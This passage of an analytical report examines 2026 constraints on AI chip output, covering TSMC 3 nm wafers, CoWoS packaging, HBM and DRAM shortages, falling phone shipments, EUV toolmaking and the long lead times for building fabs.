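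In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that logic had limited chip output less than the other two constraints in 2024 and 2025, but expected it to become more limiting over the next few years as AI chips moved to 3 nm. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had said that 3 nm wafers were already one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest.

### The move to 3 nm

A newer process node fits more transistors into each square millimetre and uses less energy per calculation. Both matter for AI chips, because their dies are already close to the largest size a lithography machine can print and data centres have limited electricity. But defects ruin a larger share of large dies, so AI chip designers usually adopt a new node after phone makers, whose dies are much smaller.

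The large AI chip designers waited longer than usual to move to 3 nm. TSMC's first version, which first brought in revenue in 2023, had poor yields and cost too much for the extra density it offered. A later version, N3E, was cheaper and needed far fewer of the most expensive lithography steps. The designers then moved to 3 nm within about two years of each other.

| Designer | Earlier chip | Newer chip |
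|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell, 5 nm family | Rubin, 3 nm |
| Google | TPUv6, 5 nm | TPUv7, 3 nm |
| Amazon | Trainium2, 5 nm | Trainium3, 3 nm |
| AMD | MI350, 3 nm | MI400, 2 nm for computing, 3 nm for other dies |

Other data-centre chips have also moved to 3 nm, including those in the newest network switches, some of the chips that process signals for optical cables, and Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor (CPU) that works alongside Rubin. Each additional rack of accelerators therefore adds to demand for 3 nm wafers through several kinds of chip.

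In a model by Chiam and colleagues, AI accelerators and the CPUs and networking chips that go with them take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and phones and other processors use all the rest. The AI share rises to 86 per cent in 2027, even though TSMC is adding capacity. Some phone chips will have moved to 2 nm by then, partly because 3 nm wafers are so hard to get. In the model, TSMC's 3 nm lines also run at more than 100 per cent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because other factories take over some of the steps.

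This weakens the argument that AI companies can always outbid phone makers. A buyer with 10 per cent of the market can double its purchases by taking a ninth of everyone else's supply, but a buyer with 86 per cent can gain little from the remaining 14. To keep growing, it needs new factories for logic wafers nearly as much as for packaging or memory.

### What the phone makers' wafers would yield

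Phones are the largest remaining source of 3 nm wafers that AI companies could take over. Chiam and colleagues expected phone sales to fall in 2026 because memory had become expensive, and estimated how many AI chips the freed wafers would make. Phone chips account for 437,000 of the 3 nm wafers that TSMC starts in 2026. Five per cent of those wafers would make about 100,000 Rubins or 300,000 TPUv7s, and 25 per cent would make about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million TPUv7s.

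These numbers are surprisingly low. A quarter of 437,000 wafers is about 109,000, so the estimate implies 6.4 Rubins per wafer. Each Rubin has two logic dies near the maximum size, and a wafer has room for 64 such dies, enough for 32 Rubins. With the yields assumed earlier, 21 of those 32 would work, so the same 109,000 wafers would make 2.3 million Rubins, more than three times the published figure.

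Chiam and colleagues give no reason for the difference. The most likely reason is that they count the other 3 nm chips that a Rubin needs, such as its share of a Vera CPU (one for every two Rubins), the switches and the optical chips. Those chips probably don't explain the whole difference. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, each Rubin takes up the space of ten large dies. Allowing for defects, its own two logic dies use about three of those spaces, and half a CPU and a share of some switches are unlikely to fill the other seven. Yields on a new design may also have been below 67 per cent, and some wafers that TSMC starts late in the year would not become finished chips before 2027.

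The estimate for TPUs works out to about 14 per wafer, twice as many as for Rubin. This could be because Google's systems use less additional 3 nm silicon, but TPUv7 may also have smaller dies.

A quarter of the phone wafers could therefore provide an estimated 700,000 to roughly two million Rubins, if Nvidia could also find the memory and packaging. At 288 GB each, two million Rubins would need 576 million GB of HBM.

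### Supply at the end of 2026

TSMC has increased its 3 nm output considerably. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm wafers made up 33 per cent of its wafer revenue, and its total revenue was $46.7 billion, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report by the business outlet Yicai. If wafers bring in about 85 per cent of TSMC's revenue, as they did in 2025, 3 nm wafers earned roughly $13 billion in the quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from higher prices. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and building new factories.

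On the October earnings call, Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers were raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink. A month earlier, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) had reported shortages of all three. Nvidia and Apple had most of the capacity, and Amazon had recently obtained more at 3 nm.

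Google reportedly cut its 2026 production plan from four million TPUs to three million. Even the lower number looks ambitious given Epoch AI's figures. Epoch projected about 440,000 TPUs for the first quarter, and its later estimates imply about 485,000 in the second and 800,000 in the third. That makes about 1.7 million in nine months, so Google would need nearly 1.3 million in the last quarter to reach three million and nearly 2.3 million to reach four. The cut does not show which input Google was short of.

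Shortages have also spread to cheaper parts. One is the substrate, a small, dense circuit board that sits under the interposer of every AI chip and connects the package to the server's main board. Wang (2026), in *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, expects a shortage of high-end substrates in 2026 that widens in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia is paying Ibiden of Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Unimicron of Taiwan in advance so that they can expand to 2.5 times their present capacity within three years. Unimicron's new lines will start up in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full output by mid-2028. Every package needs a substrate, so substrate supply is in effect a fourth term in the formula for chip output.

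Broadcom, which helps Google turn its TPU designs into chips and also makes network switches, says optical components and printed circuit boards limit its supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). Optical components turn electrical signals into light for the cables between racks. Without them, a company may have plenty of finished chips but be unable to connect them into a working system. Chen reported in June, in *AI hands foundries pricing power* (2026), that AI demand has even tightened the supply of power-management chips, which are made on much older production lines.

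Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sounded more relaxed about supply in October. He said Broadcom was overcoming its shortages of wafers and memory and that its biggest constraint would be capital, according to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*. EconoTimes does not date the remarks about optical parts and circuit boards, so it is unclear whether Tan's assessment is more recent. Tan was also speaking about his own company, and a large customer can secure enough wafers for itself while the market as a whole remains short.

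### Whether packaging is loosening

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), from a semiconductor consultancy, disputes that packaging is still a serious limit, arguing that factories are catching up. It cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and that the shortfall would shrink from about 20 per cent of demand to about 10 per cent. It argues that the constraint is now HBM, particularly how much Nvidia orders from each of its three approved makers.

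Chiam and colleagues had also described packaging as "tight but easing" in March. They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging lines than its supply of 3 nm wafers could fill. Customers can also have outside firms such as ASE and Amkor do some of the packaging, or use Intel's competing process, EMIB, which Google and Amazon have started to adopt.

But in July, when an analyst asked about competition from EMIB, Wei replied that TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed the competition because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if at least some customers could have had more wafers but lacked the packaging to use them, which is the opposite of what the SemiAnalysis model implies. Wei had little reason to exaggerate, since he was telling customers that they might do well to look elsewhere.

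Part of the disagreement may come from counting packaging capacity in wafers, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the largest area that can be printed in one exposure, and is developing versions of nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). By the dies-per-wafer formula, a wafer holds about 14 packages of three times that area but only 6 of five times. If every customer moved from the smaller size to the larger, TSMC would have to more than double its CoWoS capacity to produce the same number of packages, although each would hold more silicon.

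The two views also conflict less than they seem to. A packaging shortfall of 10 per cent, rather than 20, still limits output if there is enough logic and memory for more than 90 per cent of demand. The reports from July to October suggest that all three inputs were close to their limits, and that the scarcest one differed between customers and between chips. A large increase in only one input would then add little output. If there is enough logic for 100 chips, packaging for 95 and memory for 92, then 20 per cent more packaging adds no chips, and 20 per cent more memory adds only three.

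## The memory shortage

Until memory makers build new factories, making more HBM for AI companies means making less memory for other products. HBM and ordinary DRAM, the working memory of servers, laptops, phones and cars, start out on the same kind of wafer in the same factories. A gigabyte of HBM takes up three to four times as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM means three to four fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

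### How HBM is built

A stack of HBM usually has 8 or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data to and from the logic die. Thousands of metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry power and signals through the layers. Memory makers build upwards because there is little room beside the logic die. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that HBM can sit along only two of the logic die's edges, since the other two hold the connections to the rest of the system.

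Each stack also has a very wide connection to the logic die. HBM4, the generation that entered mass production in 2026, has 2,048 data lines per stack. Samsung's version runs each line at 11.7 gigabits per second, according to 快科技's *三星HBM4报价超前代3倍* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Dividing by eight to turn gigabits into gigabytes, one stack can deliver

2,048 × 11.7 ÷ 8 ≈ 3,000 GB per second.

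An ordinary server memory module delivers 50 to 100 GB per second, according to Naji's *Total Recall*, an analysis from the investment bank William Blair.

The vias take up space that could otherwise store data. SemiAnalysis puts the density of one of SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM dies at 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre and that of its HBM3 at 0.16, so the HBM3 needs 1.85 times the area to store the same amount of data.

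Stacking adds further losses, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98 per cent chance of working after assembly, about 78 per cent of 12-layer stacks work (0.98¹²), and about 72 per cent of 16-layer stacks. For HBM to need three times the area of ordinary DRAM, rather than 1.85 times, the share of it that works would have to be about 38 per cent lower than for ordinary DRAM.

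Chiam and colleagues put the ratio at about three for the HBM in use before 2026 and nearly four for HBM4. The increase is partly because HBM4 has more data lines, which TrendForce says makes the dies larger. It is also because Nvidia wants about 11 gigabits per second on each line, which memory makers struggle to reach with acceptable yields. AMD's MI400 gets a similar total bandwidth from 12 slower stacks instead of Nvidia's eight. AMD can therefore use dies that are too slow for Nvidia, but it needs 50 per cent more memory per chip.

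### Memory per chip

The table shows how quickly the HBM on each chip has grown. Its last column gives the ordinary DRAM that the same wafers could have produced, which is three times the HBM for the older chips and four times for those with HBM4.

| Chip | HBM (GB) | Ordinary DRAM from the same wafers (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 240 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 420 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 860 |
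| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 288 | 1,150 |
| AMD MI400 (2026) | 432 | 1,730 |

One Rubin thus uses as much wafer area as the memory of 144 phones with 8 GB each. Each pair of Rubins also shares a Vera CPU with 1,536 GB of LPDDR, the kind of memory used in phones, cars and robots. That is three times as much as Vera's predecessor, Grace, has. The Vera adds 768 GB per Rubin, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 1,900 GB of ordinary DRAM, compared with about 1,100 GB for a B300 with its share of a Grace. Nvidia's move from the B300 to Rubin therefore increases demand for memory wafers by about 70 per cent per chip, even though the amount of HBM has not changed.

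Rubin Ultra, the next version, was to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin. Nvidia now reportedly prefers 8-layer stacks to 12-layer stacks for it. According to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*, people at an industry conference in August told the investment bank Cantor that Nvidia could not get enough HBM for its planned shipments of about 15 million GPUs, so it was putting less on each. Some investors instead took the change as a sign of weak demand.

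Memory also accounts for most of the cost of making a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. About $20 billion of the $30 billion increase went on HBM. HBM's share of component spending rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025.

### When ordinary DRAM became more profitable

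Memory makers used to have a simple reason to choose HBM. Naji writes that it sold for three to four times the price of ordinary DRAM and earned more per wafer. The comparison depends on two ratios:

revenue per HBM wafer ÷ revenue per ordinary wafer = price ratio ÷ area ratio.

At four times the price and three times the wafer area per gigabyte, HBM brings in 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 times as much revenue per wafer as ordinary DRAM. But makers usually fix HBM prices for a year, while they renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter. If the price of ordinary DRAM triples during that year, HBM costs only 1.33 times as much per gigabyte and brings in 1.33 ÷ 3 = 0.44 times as much per wafer.

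Something like this happened in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had neared or passed those on contracted HBM. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described Korean reports that SK Hynix was slowing its conversion of lines to HBM4 and moving capacity to ordinary DRAM. *내년 HBM4 가격 두 배 전망⋯범용 D램·낸드는 고점* (권, 2026) reported that ordinary DRAM became more profitable than HBM during the year.

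AI chip designers therefore have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory for more HBM. Each wafer that moves to HBM makes ordinary DRAM scarcer and raises the price they have to match. Much of the competing demand also comes from the AI industry. North American cloud companies' extra orders for server memory were the main cause of the rise in third-quarter contract prices, according to 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). These companies need this memory partly for the general-purpose servers that run AI agents' tools and programs, so a company like Google is short of both HBM and ordinary DRAM.

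The memory makers used this position in their negotiations for 2027. HBM3E, the previous generation, has been selling for about $12 per gigabyte, and Samsung asked $32 for HBM4. According to 박, Cantor heard that SK Hynix would charge Nvidia $32, Broadcom $36 and AMD $40, although some in the market had expected Nvidia to pay little more than $20. TrendForce gave a range of $24 to $44 in November, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

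At $12 per gigabyte, 288 GB of HBM costs about $3,500. At $32 per gigabyte, it costs about $9,200. The 432 GB on an MI400 would cost about $17,300 at AMD's reported price of about $40 per gigabyte. Nvidia can probably absorb the difference or pass it on to customers, since it sold the much smaller H100 for $34,000.

Higher prices may not be enough to make HBM more profitable than ordinary DRAM again. In the example above, a price rise from $12 to $32 multiplies revenue per gigabyte by 2.7, but the move to HBM4 also reduces the gigabytes per wafer by a quarter. Revenue per wafer therefore only doubles, from 0.44 to 0.89 times that of ordinary DRAM, and HBM costs more to process. The investment firm Bernstein also expects the gap in profitability to narrow in 2027, 권 reports. Samsung has nevertheless sold all its HBM for the year, and customers are still asking for more.

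### Memory prices at the end of 2026

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 per cent in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which forecast another 20 per cent rise in the fourth. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. The average price customers paid rose more slowly, probably because HBM and some long-term contracts had fixed or capped prices. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) puts the second-quarter increase at 47 per cent.

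TrendForce estimates a fourth-quarter price rise of 10 to 15 per cent for ordinary DRAM, or 15 to 20 per cent with HBM included. Samsung raised its prices by around 20 per cent, the top of that range, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 per cent in ordinary DRAM prices over the year.

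LPDDR prices are also still rising, though more slowly than in the third quarter, according to the TrendForce outlook summarised in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Phone makers are producing fewer phones and need less LPDDR, which would normally lower the price, but memory makers are also moving capacity to servers, so supplies remain tight.

DRAM sales reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter, more than the world spent on all kinds of memory chips in 2024. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the 2024 total at $165 billion.

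Large cloud companies pay much of this bill. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that DRAM and NAND flash, the memory used for storage, would take up 47 per cent of their capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total capital spending would grow by half. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, $102 of it on memory and only $48 on everything else.

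These companies would spend 50 per cent more but have less money for logic dies, buildings and power equipment. That is hard to reconcile with the rising orders TSMC reports, so the 68 per cent figure may prove too high.

### Fewer phones and computers

The shortage has affected cheap devices most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Phone makers' memory costs have risen by about 350 per cent in a year, according to the market research firm IDC (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). If the memory in a $150 phone used to cost $20, it now costs about $90. The maker has to raise the price steeply, fit less memory or stop selling the phone.

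Phone shipments fell by 22 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the largest fall IDC has recorded. IDC expects 1.09 billion phones to ship in 2026, 14 per cent fewer than in 2025, and 953 million in 2027. It expects PC shipments to fall by 14 per cent to 255 million in 2026, and to 227 million in 2027. The average price of a phone will rise by 29 per cent in 2026 and by another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682, according to Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*.

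The decline is almost entirely in phones that cost less than $200. IDC counts 533 million of them in 2025 and expects about 180 million in 2027. Subtracting these from total shipments leaves about 740 million phones at $200 or more in 2025 and 770 million in 2027. Some of these are the same cheap models at higher prices, but there is little sign that buyers of expensive phones are going without.

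Forecasters differ more about 2027 than about 2026. Counterpoint, another research firm, also expects phone shipments to fall by 14 per cent in 2026 but only 6 per cent in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

Memory may be even scarcer for buyers without long-term contracts than the overall figures suggest. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters, but TrendForce says total DRAM shipments are still growing. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the memory left after the makers fill their large contracts. IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of all DRAM and NAND capacity.

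Carmakers and robot makers buy memory from the same limited supply. In June 2026, trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers, retailers and other industries asked the American government to address the shortage. The higher price is a smaller problem for a robotaxi than for a phone. If the memory in a robotaxi's onboard computer used to cost $300, the same rise brings it to $1,350, which is still a small part of the cost of the vehicle. A robotaxi company can afford that, but it still needs to find a supplier with memory to sell.

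### How much memory falling phone sales release

Falling sales of phones and PCs release some memory for AI. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much in March 2026:

| Cut in consumer shipments | Memory released (million gigabits) | Share of all DRAM demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | 3% |
| 25% | 27,690 | 7% |
| 50% | 55,390 | 14% |

A 10 per cent cut in the DRAM used by consumer devices would free only about 2.8 per cent of the total, because these devices account for about 28 per cent of demand.

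Chiam and colleagues add that a 25 per cent cut would free memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's total HBM demand. That comparison overstates the effect, because the freed memory is ordinary DRAM. HBM4 needs four times as much wafer area per gigabit, so the same wafers would make only about 6,900 million gigabits of it, or 20 per cent of HBM demand.

For a 10 per cent cut, the calculation in gigabytes is

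11,076 million gigabits ÷ 8 ≈ 1,385 million GB of ordinary DRAM,

1,385 million ÷ 4 ≈ 346 million GB of HBM4,

346 million ÷ 288 ≈ 1.2 million Rubins.

If the released memory also has to supply the Vera processors, it is enough for only about 720,000 Rubins. Memory makers would also need more equipment for making through-silicon vias. In 2025, SemiAnalysis identified this need as the main obstacle to converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM.

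Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent, and IDC's latest figures for 2026 are within that range. The fall has not ended the shortage. Chiam and colleagues predicted this too, arguing that memory makers had already planned for a decline of that size. Phone sales are falling largely because servers and AI chips have taken the memory, so most of the memory that phone makers give up already has a buyer.

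### Chips that do without HBM

Some companies avoid HBM by keeping a model's parameters on the logic die, in a type of memory called SRAM. All processors have a little SRAM for data they are about to use. Cerebras and Groq, two American chip designers, built accelerators that rely almost entirely on SRAM.

The advantage is speed, because the data hardly has to travel. Cerebras's WSE-3, from 2024, is a single chip that takes up nearly a whole 5 nm wafer. It has 44 GB of SRAM and a memory bandwidth of 21,000 TB per second, about 2,600 times that of a Blackwell chip. A wafer yields the logic dies for about 21 Blackwell-sized chips, so the WSE-3 has about 125 times as much bandwidth per wafer. This removes the usual limit on how quickly a chip can generate a single answer for one user. The design also needs no CoWoS packaging to connect the memory.

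But SRAM takes up a lot of expensive silicon. A 5 nm wafer costs $17,500, so 44 GB of SRAM on one wafer works out to about $400 per gigabyte, though the wafer price also covers the circuits that do the calculations. HBM3E costs $12 per gigabyte. *The Memory Triopoly*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the cost of SRAM per gigabyte at 100 to 1,000 times that of HBM.

The 800 GB of parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro fit into the HBM of three B300s, but they would fill 19 Cerebras wafers, which is enough silicon for the logic dies of about 400 Blackwell-sized chips. Groq's first chip had only 0.23 GB of SRAM, so the model would need about 3,500 of them. Users' caches need space too. At 10 GB each, as in the earlier example of long conversations, only four users' caches would fit on a wafer, even if it held no parameters.

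Newer process nodes barely increase SRAM density. Wing VC notes that SRAM became less than 5 per cent denser between 5 nm and 3 nm. A designer of SRAM-based chips therefore loses little by staying at 5 nm, while most other AI chip designers compete for 3 nm wafers. These chips suit customers who will pay extra for fast answers from small or medium-sized models, but replacing HBM with SRAM across the industry would take far too many wafers.

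GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, is a less radical substitute. It is slower than HBM but needs neither stacking nor CoWoS. AI chips now account for most of the growth in demand for it, according to 蘇. It is also in short supply, because it is made from DRAM wafers and memory makers are using their most advanced lines for server memory instead.

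## Why factories take years to catch up with demand

In late 2025 Google asked TSMC for more wafers. TSMC offered perhaps 5 to 10 per cent more for 2026 and otherwise told Google to plan for 2027, according to Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, in a March 2026 interview. A large increase would have required new factories. Patel says a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one. CNAS estimates that a fab takes two to four years, sometimes longer.

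### From forecast to good wafers

The table lists the stages in order. Fabs call their machines tools, and qualifying a tool means running test wafers until the results meet the specification.

| Stage | Time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Has to look 2–4 years ahead | Firm orders from customers |
| Investment decision | No fixed time; about two years in this boom | Prepayments and long contracts |
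| Building shell | 12–18 months | Faster permits, night work, buying an existing plant |
| Clean room and utilities | 6–12 months | Experienced builders, digital planning |
| Tool delivery | Many months; new orders for the scarcest tools may wait until 2029 | Ordering before the building is ready |
| Installation and qualification | 6–15 months | Better planning |
| Raising the yield | 6–12 months | Copying a process that already works elsewhere |

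The figures for construction, qualification and yield are rough. They come from a chip distributor, Supplyics (*2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*), and a software vendor, iFactory (*Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*). Supplyics' stages add up to 39 to 57 months, but most fabs take less time because the stages overlap.

Better evidence comes from Exyte, which has worked on nearly 300 fabs. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz told an industry conference that going from permits and design to the first wafers took about 20 months for a large fab in Taiwan, 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives an average of 19 months for Taiwan, but counts only to "handover", when some tools may still need to be installed.

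By Blaschitz's figures, a chipmaker that commits to a new fab in Taiwan in January 2027 could start its first wafers around September 2028 and reach good yields between March and September 2029. If the fab were in the United States, it would start in March 2030 and reach good yields six to twelve months later.

The forecast has to cover all of that time. If sales of AI computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would be 4.6 times as high after 20 months and 18 times as high after 38. If growth stopped next year, a fab built for either figure would be mostly idle. Even TSMC, which sees almost everyone's orders, has trouble forecasting demand. Its estimate of the equipment it needed nearly doubled within two quarters of 2026, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

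Patel expected clean rooms to be the tightest constraint on fab expansion in 2026 and 2027, according to Longport, a financial news site. A clean room is a hall with filtered air, since a speck of dust can ruin a die. A large one covers 40,000 square metres and holds 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. American fabs take longer to build because of permits and because builders do not work round the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Taiwanese builders also have more practice. Blaschitz says their drawings omit half of what Western drawings contain because the crews already know it.

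A large fab costs more than $20 billion, but the building accounts for only $4–6 billion of that. A chipmaker could therefore build an empty clean room early and buy the tools once orders were firm. This would put about a quarter of the money at risk and save perhaps a year and a half. Blaschitz also advises companies to build ahead of demand, although his employer makes money by building fabs.

Less time can be saved in the later stages. McKinsey's *Ramping up at warp speed*, an older article on starting up new production, estimates that better planning could cut the time this takes by 20 per cent. A cut of that size would save about four or five months of the 18 to 27 that Supplyics gives for tools and yield.

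Chipmakers can increase output fastest at their existing plants. Hamling notes in *Tooling up the CHIPS Act* that many have looked for more capacity inside their current buildings because of the long wait for clean rooms and tools. TSMC has also postponed maintenance to keep its 3 nm machines running. Postponing maintenance adds only a few wafers, though it does so within weeks, and the machines eventually need the work.

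### ASML and the other toolmakers

A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, which prints patterns with light. About 20 use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print the finest details. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies EUV machines, which cost $300–400 million each. Most of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect material come from four other companies: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

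Patel estimates how many EUV machines AI needs. To fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of DRAM. Together these wafers need about two million passes through an EUV machine. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so

machines needed for one gigawatt a year = 2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4.

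Patel rounds this to 3.5 machines, which cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Chip buyers could easily pay more for lithography, so the price of the machines does not limit their number.

ASML's own suppliers find it harder to expand. Inside the machine, lasers hit droplets of tin to produce the light, and about 18 mirrors guide it to the wafer. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the mirrors, probably with fewer than a thousand specialists. A flaw in one mirror can spoil the pattern. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

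Patel thinks low expectations also played a part. AI developers know how many chips they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and each supplier further back in the supply chain plans for fewer still. ASML's forecast fits this account. In October 2025, ASML (2025) told investors only that it did not expect 2026 sales to be below 2025 sales. Its third-quarter sales in 2026 were €11.7 billion, 56 per cent higher than a year earlier.

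ASML has since raised its plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for 2026 at about 65 standard EUV machines, planned 30 per cent more for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring the total to about 85 and then 110. In March, Patel had expected output to pass 100 only by the end of the decade, so ASML may get there two years earlier. But in October ASML said its planned supply would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). It is looking for ways to make still more in 2028, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

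By Patel's count, chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding 65, 85 and 110 in the three years to the end of 2028 would roughly double the total, growth of about 25 per cent a year. AI computing power has grown much faster than that, partly because wafers once used for phone chips now go to AI chips, and partly because new chip designs get more computing power from each wafer. As fewer phone wafers remain to be switched to AI, growth will depend more on new machines and better designs. Upgrades also help, because they let installed machines process more wafers an hour without new construction.

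### The shortage of 2020–22

A recent cause of chipmakers' caution is that carmakers and electronics companies cancelled their chip orders early in the COVID-19 pandemic because they expected a recession. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers, and the carmakers could not get it back when the economy recovered sooner than expected.

Cars worth tens of thousands of dollars each stood unfinished on factory lots because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars. The consultancy AlixPartners forecast in September 2021 that the shortage would cost the car industry $210 billion in revenue that year, though some buyers presumably bought a car later.

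Buyers then began ordering more chips than they needed, to be sure of getting enough, which can mislead chipmakers about demand. In an invented example, ten companies each need 100 chips, but the factories can make only 800, so each company gets 80 per cent of its order. Next time each orders 125, expecting to receive 100. Orders now total 1,250, the factories can fill only 64 per cent of them, and each company raises its order to 156. The shortage appears to be getting worse, although nobody needs more chips than before. If the factories expand enough to make all 1,560 chips on order, more than a third of their capacity will be idle.

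Chipmakers expanded, but real demand was lower than orders had suggested. In late 2022, SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* described a steep fall in the share of factory capacity in use and forecast a further fall in early 2023. Even some of TSMC's 7 nm lines were underused.

### Why chipmakers held back

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, just as the factories' spare capacity was growing. Spending on AI data centres then rose sharply, but TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. Since a fab takes two to four years to build, that drop in investment is a large part of the reason for the shortage in 2026.

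The decision looked reasonable at the time. The memory makers were losing money. Even in early 2025, TSMC was using only about 70 per cent of its 3 nm capacity, so new factories would have left more machines idle.

Memory makers also had an older reason for caution. When memory is scarce, prices rise and every maker builds at once, but the factories open a few years later, often after demand has weakened. These cycles have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. Managers at those three, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have watched competitors go bankrupt after expanding too fast.

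TSMC also has more to lose from building too much than from building too little. A shortage keeps its factories full, and most customers have no alternative supplier, whereas overbuilding would leave it with factories that cost more than $20 billion each and lose value even when idle. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that expanding carelessly would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure".

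TSMC has since invested more boldly. It spent about $100 billion on factories and equipment in the three years to 2025 and planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026. Most of the wafers from factories it starts building with this money will arrive in 2028 or later.

### Whether today's orders are inflated

Chip buyers now have the same reason to order too much as in 2021. In November 2025, Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced wafers was about three times what it could make. A buyer who expects to receive a third of an order may well order three times what it needs. Forss (2026) argues in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment.

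Chip companies could also duplicate each other's orders without meaning to exaggerate demand. Patel's firm tracks data centres under construction and finds many that could hold either Nvidia's chips or another company's. If Nvidia and Google both order wafers for chips to fill the same building, TSMC sees twice the real demand.

The main reply is that buyers are now committing their own money. Patel says Nvidia secured its large share of TSMC's capacity by placing early wafer orders that it could not cancel or return, and that buyers may also pay deposits. Nvidia had $90 billion of long-term contracts by March 2026 and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory*, says Apple has taken on $33 billion of new purchase obligations to secure supplies and SK Hynix has sold its output through 2029.

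TSMC also checks orders by asking makers of circuit boards and memory whether the customer has secured enough of their products to use the wafers. A company that ordered wafers only as a precaution would probably not have bought matching memory at 2026 prices.

These commitments make deliberate double ordering much less likely than in 2021, but buyers may still have misjudged demand. A cloud company can order only the chips it expects to need and still find in 2029 that its customers want half as many. If the order can't be cancelled, much of the loss falls on the buyer instead of the chipmaker, provided the buyer can still pay.

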